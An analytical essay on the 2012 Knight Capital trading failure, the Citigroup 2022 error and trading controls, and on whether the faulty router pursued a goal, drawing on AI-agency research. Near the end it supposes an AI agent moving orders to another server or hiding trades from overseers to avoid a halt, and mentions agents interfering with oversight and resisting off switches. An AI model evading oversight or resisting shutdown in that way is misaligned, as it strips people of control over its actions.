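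Such a check would have been fairly simple. For each parent order, a separate program could have added the shares SMARS had traded to those in its open child orders, and blocked any new child order that would take the total above what the customer wanted. For a customer who wanted 500 shares, it would have blocked the sixth child order for 100 shares.

Knight's staff also had a warning before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Retail orders for pre-market trading, which were separate from the 212 orders, triggered these e-mails. By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

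The e-mails were, as the SEC said, a potential opportunity to fix the problem before the opening, but their wording was unhelpful. Everyone at Knight believed that Power Peg was out of use, so a message that it was disabled might have seemed reassuring unless the reader wondered why something was still trying to run it. Still, 97 errors from a router on the first day of a new function deserved a look. Nobody used the e-mails to diagnose the problem after the opening either, though they pointed almost directly to the cause.

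Knight also had a price cap. SMARS could not buy at more than 9.5 percent above the best ask, or sell at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, at the time it received the parent order. The cap limited the price of each trade but not the number of trades. It also did not apply to orders received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. Even if the cap had applied, it would probably have made little difference in most of the 154 stocks, since the SEC reported price moves of more than ten percent in only 37 of them. It might have prevented the worst overpayments in those 37.

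The most promising safeguard was a $2 million limit on what Knight called the 33 Account, counting long and short positions together. This account temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Shares that SMARS bought after a customer's order was complete therefore ended up there, so the size of the account was a fairly direct measure of the fault. At the average rate, the position passed the limit in about a second, and it eventually reached more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to any program that could block orders.

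Knight's main tool for watching its risk was a screen called PMON, which showed positions after trades had taken place. It did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them, and it sent no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made it less accurate. Senior staff still saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account mixed positions from several sources.

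Knight's staff therefore probably spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, rather than noticing it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved strangely, and no guidance for its engineers on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, and an engineer may hesitate to do that without clear authority. Knight could have decided in advance, in a written rule, when engineers should disconnect a system.

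### The attempt to undo the update

Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new retail code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They presumably suspected that code because it had gone into use that morning. Returning to the previous version of a program is a standard remedy and usually a good one, since that version has a record of working.

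The previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so the seven good servers now had the same fault as the eighth. Every flagged order now reached Power Peg, compared with about one in eight before the change if Knight spread orders evenly.

The old version had seemed safe only because orders did not carry the flag when Knight was using that version. To make it harmless again, the engineers would also have had to stop setting the flag on new orders. Even then, they would have needed to shut down the eighth server, where the loops were already running.

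The SEC did not say when the engineers removed the code or how much of the loss resulted from the removal. It is also slightly unclear which orders the removal affected, because the SEC said that the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, but that additional incoming orders started Power Peg after the removal. Perhaps some of the 212 were still waiting for a server, or the count leaves out later orders.

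### How the time to halt limits the damage

A simple formula shows how large a runaway position can become:

exposure ≤ order rate × order size × time to halt

The order rate is the highest number of orders per second, and the order size is the highest value of a single order. If a router can send at most ten orders a second, each worth at most $2,000, and someone can always stop it within 60 seconds, its unwanted position cannot exceed 10 × $2,000 × 60, or $1.2 million.

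The formula gives an upper bound only if a control enforces the maximum rate and size. Knight had no suitable cap on how fast SMARS sent orders, so its average pace on 1 August gives only a rough idea of what an earlier halt would have achieved. The table scales down the position and the loss in two ways.

| Time to halt | Unwanted position | Loss, if proportional to time | Loss, if proportional to time squared |
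|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 | $63 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $227,000 |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

The cost of the spread grows in proportion to the number of trades, and the cost of moving the price grows roughly with the square of that number. So the real loss after one minute would probably have been between $227,000 and $10 million, unless trading was much heavier than average at the start. Even the higher figure is less than three weeks of Knight's 2011 profit before tax.

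A person cannot reliably stop a router within a second. Stopping it within a minute is feasible if someone is watching, has a switch and is allowed to use it without finding the cause first, but any faster stop has to be automatic.

Knight could also have limited the order rate or the order size. But each child order was a normal size, and the router was meant to send many orders quickly, so a strict cap on either would have interfered with ordinary business. A cap on the total position works better because it applies whichever factor has gone wrong. As an automatic stop, the $2 million limit might have caused too many false alarms, but Knight could have set it much higher. At the average pace, even a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds.

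The formula limits the position, but that does not always limit the loss. A firm that buys shares can lose no more than it paid for them, but a firm that sells shares short can lose more than it received, because the price it may have to pay to buy them back has no upper limit.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, used the Knight case to illustrate a formula for the expected loss from an automated system, meaning the average loss over many uses:

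E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it occurs.

They give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide on loans. Suppose 3% of decisions involve a failure, 85% of failures go uncaught, and each uncaught failure costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per decision. If human reviewers catch 85% of the failures, only 15% go uncaught and the expected loss falls to $225, although the system fails just as often.

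It is useful to separate the chance of a failure from the chance that it does harm. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations put too much effort into preventing failures and too little into containing them. They point out that engineers can measure containment, for example by how quickly a kill switch works. Knight fits this argument well, since it had nothing in place to stop a faulty router from sending orders to the market.

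Their figures for Knight are much less convincing. They set the level of automation at 0.9 and also used 0.9 as the probability that a failure would lead to harm. They took $500 million as the maximum exposure and put the loss of $440 million on the left-hand side:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which they describe as near-certain failure for each deployment.

That conclusion does not follow, because the left-hand side should be an average over many deployments, including those that went well. Srivastava and Sah used the loss from one deployment they already knew had gone badly. By the same reasoning, a family that lost a $440,000 house in a fire could conclude that a fire had been almost certain. One loss gives some information about how severe failures are, but very little about how often they happen.

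The result also depends heavily on the maximum exposure of $500 million, which the paper calls an estimate but does not derive. With a maximum exposure of $1 billion, the same calculation would give a failure probability of 49%. The actual position of $6.65 billion would give 7%, and the realised loss of $440 million would give an impossible 111%.

A probability of 98% is also hard to reconcile with Knight's history. Multiplied by the 0.9, it implies an 88% chance of harm from each deployment. The chance of ten deployments in a row without harm would be about one in two billion, and Knight had presumably updated SMARS more than ten times. A proper estimate would require the number of updates and the number that failed. If one update in 500 had failed, for example, the estimate would be 0.2%.

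Srivastava and Sah also estimated that with a five-minute halt and human approval for unusual orders, the expected loss would have been $74 million, 83% less than the actual loss. But this figure comes almost entirely from their assumption that the chance of harm would fall from 0.9 to 0.15. Similarly, their estimate of a 90% reduction from better testing comes from assuming that the probability of failure would fall to 0.1.

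The five-minute halt is modeled as a lower chance of losing $500 million, but a halt mainly makes the loss smaller. If Knight had lost money at a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited its loss to about $51 million.

They describe the case as illustrative and leave empirical tests to later work. They also acknowledge that a high level of automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software, in which case the chance of failure would depend on the level of automation.

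### Earlier warnings at Knight and other firms

Knight had made a similar mistake ten months earlier. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to set the prices it quoted, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight's response was sensible but narrow. According to the SEC, Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. The second change was in effect an automatic stop, which SMARS lacked. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight would have struggled to predict the failure of Power Peg from this incident, but it could have seen that a faulty system might trade for some time before anyone stopped it.

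Other firms had similar incidents. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago two months after the accident, summarised interviews with more than 30 people and organisations in the industry. It reported that two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms interviewed, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. So had every exchange interviewed and two of the four clearing firms, which guarantee and settle trades for others. These samples are small, but they suggest that runaway algorithms were fairly common and that most did far less damage than Knight's.

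The interviews also help explain why firms put up with weak controls. Checking an order takes time, and a slower order may miss the best price. Most firms that built their own trading systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. A few said they adapted old code and put it into use within minutes. Some clearing firms relied entirely on the exchanges to catch mistakes, although one exchange said it could not detect an algorithm that built up a position slowly.

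At one firm, someone repairing a runaway algorithm introduced a bug that caused a second algorithm to run away. Like Knight's removal of its new code, this shows the risk of changing software in a hurry. The Chicago Fed suggested controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a kill switch and limits on the number of orders in a given period, the position and the money lost. The limits could work even if nobody understood the fault.

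### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents like this one. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators do. In these systems, parts interact in ways that people do not foresee (complex interactions), and a problem spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Perrow also argued that safety devices can add to the danger by making a system more complicated.

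Research on high-reliability organisations is more optimistic. These organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They pay close attention to small failures and let people with the relevant expertise take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, applied both theories to financial markets. They drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions, and on visits to Tyler Capital, a London trading firm of about 50 people. They concluded that automated markets are prone to normal accidents, but that individual firms can reduce the risk by adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations.

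The Knight case supports this mixed view. The reused flag and the old code interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the market moved too fast for the engineers to keep up. But the accident does not look inevitable, since a second person could have checked the eighth server and someone could have read the e-mails. Knight's narrow response to the October 2011 loss is also what the high-reliability researchers warn against.

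Even a careful firm can need a lot of time to stop its trading system. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables through which Tyler Capital monitored its trading in the United States. Its trading system, in a data centre in Illinois, kept working. Staff took almost 30 minutes to follow a prepared procedure, decide that their backup method of monitoring was too slow, and use the kill switch.

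The delay did no harm, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster if the trading system itself failed. Even so, a position growing at Knight's average pace would have reached about $4.4 billion in half an hour. Min and Borch suggest that firms may need comprehensive automatic controls to support their staff. Their evidence from Tyler Capital may be somewhat flattering to the firm, which let them use its name and hoped to set a standard for the industry, though they checked employees' accounts against internal documents. They thought the firm had probably gone further than most others.

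They also point out that stopping can be harmful if many firms do it at once. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, delays in market data led many firms' programs to withdraw from trading as a precaution, which left fewer buyers while prices were falling. Regulators did not think these withdrawals played a dominant role, but some later researchers disagreed. This is a good reason to be careful with rules that would make every firm stop on the same signal, but not to keep a single faulty router running, especially one that was pushing prices away from their normal level.

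### The rule that already required limits

Knight could probably have avoided most of the loss by connecting its limits to an automatic stop, which US law already required. Under the market access rule, brokers had to have controls that prevented orders from exceeding pre-set capital thresholds for the firm as a whole and blocked orders that were clearly mistaken or duplicated. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until 30 November, eight months before SMARS failed.

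Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with the trading and technology staff, and they concluded that Knight complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. This method can find a broken control but is much less likely to find a missing one. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block orders.

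Later reviews had the same weakness. Staff disagreed about whether they had to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. They also spent much time correcting the written description of the controls, which omitted important parts of the business until July 2012. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and found that he believed the controls were adequate.

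The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. It thought that some of the SEC's findings, such as the lack of a second technician to review new code, resembled a different regulation that the SEC had only proposed. Knight may therefore have had some excuse for not knowing exactly how to manage its software, but much less for the missing capital thresholds, which the rule mentioned explicitly.

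The effect of a legal duty to have automatic limits depends on whether firms recognise where they need them. Fines probably add little to a firm's motivation, because Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost. The loss itself was a stronger lesson for the industry. In *HFT firms ‘learned a lot’ from Knight Capital loss*, Marc Vesecky, chief risk officer of the trading firm Tower Research Capital, described a range of controls his firm used because things can go wrong so quickly.

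In the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the automatic link between capital thresholds and new orders. Rules also became more detailed in Europe, where a law called MiFID II has since 2018 required firms that use trading algorithms to test them, monitor them and prevent mistaken orders. Min and Borch found that it leaves firms a lot of freedom in how they do this, so a firm could comply without becoming much safer.

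### Citigroup's error in May 2022

Because Knight had no working automatic limits, its accident shows little about how well such limits perform. An error at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022 is more informative. A trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million entered an order for $444 billion.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large British banks and investment firms, explained how this happened in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the total value, but its price data was missing, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the number the trader expected.

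The software showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only 18 visible at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could and did dismiss without reading. One soft block, meant to warn about the order's total value, was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the system could not find the total because market data was missing.

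The table shows how much of the mistaken order remained after each control. The figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave in the market.

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Intended by the trader | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks at order entry | $196 billion |
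| Left after further blocks, and sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm's controls suspended some orders | about $26 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The limits stopped most of the order, but the rest was still hundreds of times too large. Citigroup avoided a much greater loss mainly because the algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute, somewhat slower than Knight's position had grown on average. The trader cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss. A major index of European shares still fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

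The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to individual stocks. Citigroup's limit was $2 billion per stock, and the order contained 349 stocks, so a trader could in principle have sold $698 billion without exceeding it. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million per stock, which would still allow about $87 billion for the same order. Only a limit on the whole order would reliably have caught the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

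Another control suspended orders in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. Even a good automatic limit can become ineffective if staff relax it for a temporary reason and then forget about it.

Alerts to staff helped no more than they had at Knight. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the colleague covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing that the desk's position was wrong.

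Citigroup also had earlier warnings. In May 2018 it lost $2.7 million after buying two million shares in one company without making the matching sale, partly because staff saw an alert too late. The PRA considered the 2022 failings especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls. It acknowledged that the firm had corrected a significant majority of the problems its internal reviews had found.

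The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a German subsidiary of the bank almost €13 million. Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reported that the subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring to London but was still responsible for it.

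### Recent reviews of trading controls

Controls seem considerably better than in 2012, at least at the firms regulators have examined. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before trading. Many blocked orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm's own systems, a point at which Knight had no effective check.

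The FCA was less satisfied with how some firms managed their software. Some had no formal written procedures for putting new algorithms into use, a problem Knight also had in 2012, and at some it was unclear who was responsible for the controls. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the FCA had used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm, to make sure two of the ten firms improved.

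In the United States, the market access rule still applies. FINRA, the body through which the brokerage industry regulates itself, publishes an annual report on its inspections. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* summarises FINRA's advice that brokers choose market access limits that suit their business and document any adjustments during the day. Such a record makes it harder for a temporary change to become permanent by accident, as happened at Citigroup.

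The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, reached a more mixed conclusion than the FCA. A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, apparently the one set off by Citigroup's error, prompted ESMA and national regulators to review trading controls in 2024. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reported that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

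The briefing is not binding, but it clarifies which systems the EU's rules cover. Software that splits orders counts as algorithmic trading, but a router that only chooses where to send them does not. The rules would have covered SMARS because it split orders. ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after certain changes, such as changes to how it splits orders. Knight's 2005 change to the stop rule would probably have counted as such a change, if anyone had still thought of Power Peg as an algorithm in use.

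EU supervisors now also expect firms to compare the combined size of the child orders with the size of the parent order, to catch runaway loops. This check would have stopped Power Peg. But Power Peg had a similar stop rule of its own until Knight accidentally disabled it, so the check is much safer in a separate system that router updates cannot change.

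## Whether the router pursued a goal

While Power Peg's stop rule worked, the router stopped buying shares once the customer had enough, as a person trying to complete the order would have. After Knight accidentally broke the rule, the router kept buying regardless of how many shares the customer already had. The working version looks at least a little like an agent, much more so than the broken one. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes to pursue a goal, but the broken version fits nearly all of their definitions less well.

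### Maximising a utility function

In economics and much of AI research, an agent is something that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares. A utility function could add a point for each share bought up to 500 and subtract a point for each share after that. The router as designed behaved like a maximiser of this function, because it sent child orders while they raised the score and stopped when another would have lowered it. The router as it ran kept sending child orders after the customer's order was filled, which fits a different function that adds a point for every share traded, without limit.

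That fit proves very little. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an observation used by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even the behaviour of a creature that only twitches. The function can assign one point to whatever the creature does next and zero to the alternatives.

A stricter and more useful version of the definition requires the system to predict where each action would lead, score the resulting states, and pick the action with the best score. SMARS may have done a little of this when it chose venues, since the SEC wrote that it sent child orders "based on the available liquidity". But nothing in the SEC's description suggests that Power Peg predicted the results of further trading before it continued. As designed, Power Peg only compared two numbers, and in the broken version that comparison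 no longer worked.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) tied goals to prediction in *True Believers*. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes the thing will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks a thing really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

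The router as designed passes Dennett's test about as well as a thermostat, which he considers an extremely degenerate case. Saying that the router believes it has bought 300 shares and wants 500 correctly predicts that it will send more orders, but anyone who knows the loop can predict this from the design stance with less effort. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. If we say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is, but we already knew that.

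*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, in which attributing a goal is justified only if no single mechanism explains the same range of behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and these behaviours may have nothing in common except that they are ways of finding food. Even when the router worked as designed, it always stopped because of the same comparison, so it fails this test.

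Anyone who took the intentional stance towards the broken router would have wrongly expected it to stop when the order was full. One could still describe the router as wanting 500 shares but falsely believing that it had none, because its count stayed at zero. On that description, the fault changed only what the router believed, not its goal.

This reading is clever, but it adds as little as the story about the lectern, because "It sends orders until someone switches it off" predicts the same behaviour more simply. Dennett argues that false beliefs arise from many true ones, whereas the router's count could not have become correct whatever happened in the market. He also accepts that intentional descriptions can break down when something malfunctions, just as nobody can draw the normal wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier.

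### Feedback control

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They wrote that signals from the goal "restrict outputs which would otherwise go beyond the goal". The stop rule worked almost exactly this way, using the exchanges' trade reports as the signals.

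So the router, as designed, was purposeful in a weak sense. It was less purposeful than a target-seeking torpedo, an example used by Rosenblueth and colleagues, because the torpedo can correct its course in either direction. The router's stop rule could prevent further purchases but apparently could not sell excess shares it had already bought. Rosenblueth and colleagues also contrast a cat, which runs towards where a mouse is going to be, with an amoeba, which merely follows a source. The router resembled the amoeba, since it made no forecasts and reacted only to trades that had already happened.

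Knight cut this feedback when it disabled the count. Exchanges still reported the trades, and another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but neither affected whether Power Peg sent another order. Power Peg had become more like a clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues describe as orderly but not purposeful because its movement has no final state to reach.

Badly adjusted feedback can also cause trouble. A machine may overshoot its target, correct too far, and swing more and more widely. Knight's trouble, however, came from having no feedback. The rapid purchases and sales in Exelon probably came from two separate loops, although they might look like such swings.

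The system that did the damage was therefore less goal-directed than the one Knight had intended, and a slightly more goal-directed system would have prevented nearly all of the harm. Much of the worry about AI, by contrast, is about systems that pursue a goal too hard.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

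"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse standing between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and 25% of the time the mouse slips on ice and goes in the opposite direction to the one it chose. If it chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If someone changes the odds so the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, that chance falls to 30%. A mouse that knows about the change will start choosing left, so it counts as an agent.

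The table applies this test to an order for 500 shares, normally filled in lots of 100. It assumes that the router counts every trade, whether a purchase or a sale.

| Change in the world | An agent trying to fill the order | Router as designed | Router as it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child order now buys 250 shares | Stops after two orders | Stops after two orders | Continues |
| Each order to buy now causes a sale | Switches to orders to sell | Keeps sending orders to buy, and stops after selling 500 shares | Continues |

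When each child order buys more shares, the designed router sends fewer orders, but its rule stays the same. When an order to buy has the opposite effect, the router would need a new rule and has no way to produce one. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat connected to a heater that has started to cool the room. Neither version of the router was an agent by this test, but the designed version did respond to one of the changes.

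The test has been influential. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its definition of agency on it. The test also closely matches the definition of goal pursuit given earlier.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to replace a yes-or-no answer with a probability. They compare two descriptions of a system, as a device that turns inputs into outputs and as an agent that optimises something, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is, given the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this works poorly when a system has very few options, because its behaviour is already easy to describe. The choice between sending an order and not sending one is such a case.

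MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They allow for every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero. With two options, the score is:

score = average of ln(*p*) − ln(½)

Here *p* is the probability that the best-fitting model of a system with that goal assigns to the system's actual choice. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19 (0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(½)), and one that moves at random scores zero.

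The router's task has the same form. It should send a child order if the parent order is unfilled and send nothing if it is filled. The designed router always does this correctly and scores 0.69. The broken router always sends an order, so if the two situations occur equally often, it is right half the time and scores zero, the same as choosing at random.

On 1 August, however, the situations did not occur equally often. If a parent order needed five trades and led to 19,000, the router made the wrong choice more than 99.9% of the time. Its score would then be 0.69 again, because a system that almost always makes the worst choice is as predictable as one that almost always makes the best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score, which would make the router's score −0.69.

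The broken router would also get the maximum score for a goal of sending as many orders as possible. But they warn that any system without randomness can get the maximum score for a goal defined by its own actions, so this score means little. They also acknowledge that scores can depend heavily on which situations a system encounters, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might help identify its true goals.

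Such measures are hard to compute for complex systems, so Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed a simpler one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour in altered environments with an examination of the model's internal representations. The internal workings of a short loop like the router's are much easier to examine. The designed version stored a target and an up-to-date count, while the broken one had no working count.

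*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of purpose whose lowest level is purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. The broken router belongs at that level. The router as designed is harder to place, because it stored the quantity it had to reach but could only compare that quantity with the count.

### The enchanted broom

People in AI safety often use the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to illustrate an agent that does not stop when its task is done. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps bringing water after the cauldron is full. Soares (2017) used this version in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to direct very capable AI.

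Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. It gets points for a full cauldron and nothing extra for more water. Even this seemingly modest goal can lead the broom to keep fetching water, because the program can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose a full cauldron is worth one point and the program assigns a 99.9% probability to its being full. Another bucket might protect against a leak and raise this to 99.95%. The expected score would rise from 0.999 to 0.9995, and since there is no penalty for fetching water, the broom fetches the bucket.

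Like the broom, the router kept going after its task was complete. The broom keeps track of the cauldron and pours more water to be surer of the result, but the router sent more orders because it had stopped tracking the result. Someone who saw only the water or the trades could not tell these causes apart.

The router and the broom need different remedies. A working count would have stopped the router at the right number of shares. A better gauge would make the broom more certain but never completely certain, so its designers would need to change its goal. In this example, a penalty of 0.001 points per bucket would be enough to make it stop. But Soares points out that a goal may leave out many other things people care about.

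An off switch might not work on the broom either, because if the broom can predict that being switched off will lower its expected score, it has a reason to prevent this. SMARS had no such reason, and an off switch would have worked as soon as someone used it.

The older version of the story, a poem by Goethe, is closer to what happened at Knight. The apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the broom, so he splits the broom with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water. Knight's engineers had no procedure for halting the router, and they spread the fault from one server to eight while trying to fix it.

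### The designers' purpose

One could argue that the router had a goal because its designers gave it one. Kenton and colleagues partly agree. They count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it, because if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether something is an agent always depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

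If the boundary includes Knight's staff, the whole system was clearly an agent. It tried to fill customers' orders and make money, and it changed course, though slowly, when something went wrong. But the staff's goals do not explain what the router did, because nobody wanted it to buy and sell millions of unneeded shares. Knight's programmers had wanted Power Peg to stop at the right quantity, and by 2012 Knight wanted to delete it.

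Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly argue that someone may use a gun for a definite purpose, but the gun itself does not pursue a goal. If its makers' purpose were enough to make a tool an agent, every tool would be an agent, and there would be no point in distinguishing services from agents.

### Agency as a matter of degree

It may still be too simple to say that the router had no goal. Drexler himself sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends discussing how much sense it makes to treat AI systems as agents, rather than debating whether they will be agents. Dennett likewise imagines improving a thermostat step by step. It gains the ability to see people shivering, learns some geography, and starts choosing and buying its own fuel. At some point it seems natural to say that it has beliefs about the room, but no single improvement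 makes the difference.

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) lists several dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much it influences its surroundings, and how well it adapts. The paper ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. By these standards, the fault gave the router fewer options, since it could no longer stop by itself, and made it less adaptable, but greatly increased its influence on the market. That influence accounts for the harm, but many things that are not agents, such as floods, also have influence.

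The router arguably had a very weak goal as designed, and an even weaker one or none once it broke. The case therefore shows that a system can do great damage while barely pursuing a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason they give is that a goal can be specified in more or less detail. A tennis player might be trying to win a match, or to win it within a certain time. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

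This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the router's exact score. Comparing its two versions is safer, because they had the same task and differed mainly in whether the count worked. The broken version clearly did worse if the goal was to buy exactly 500 shares. Both versions met the goal if it was to buy *at least* 500, but no customer would have described the order that way.

### What a capable agent might have done

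A capable agent trying to fill the customers' orders would probably have done much better than SMARS. If its count had failed, it would have had a reason to look for other evidence, such as the record elsewhere in Knight's system that the orders were full. An agent trying to make money for Knight would also have had a reason to stop, since the firm was losing money quickly.

With a badly chosen goal, the same abilities could have made things worse. An agent that tried to trade as many shares as possible might have moved its orders to another server when engineers disconnected the first, or hidden the trades from the people watching Knight's positions. Developers have observed AI agents interfering with oversight. SMARS did none of this, and the fault spread only because of what Knight's engineers did.

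A system can have a goal without resisting a halt. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of satellite navigation, which is somewhat goal-directed but does not try to preserve itself. The danger is greater if a system can foresee a halt, can prevent it, and would achieve more of its goal by doing so. Knight's router met none of these conditions, and the firm still took about 45 minutes to stop it.

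## What the claim about bounded services says, and which bounds failed

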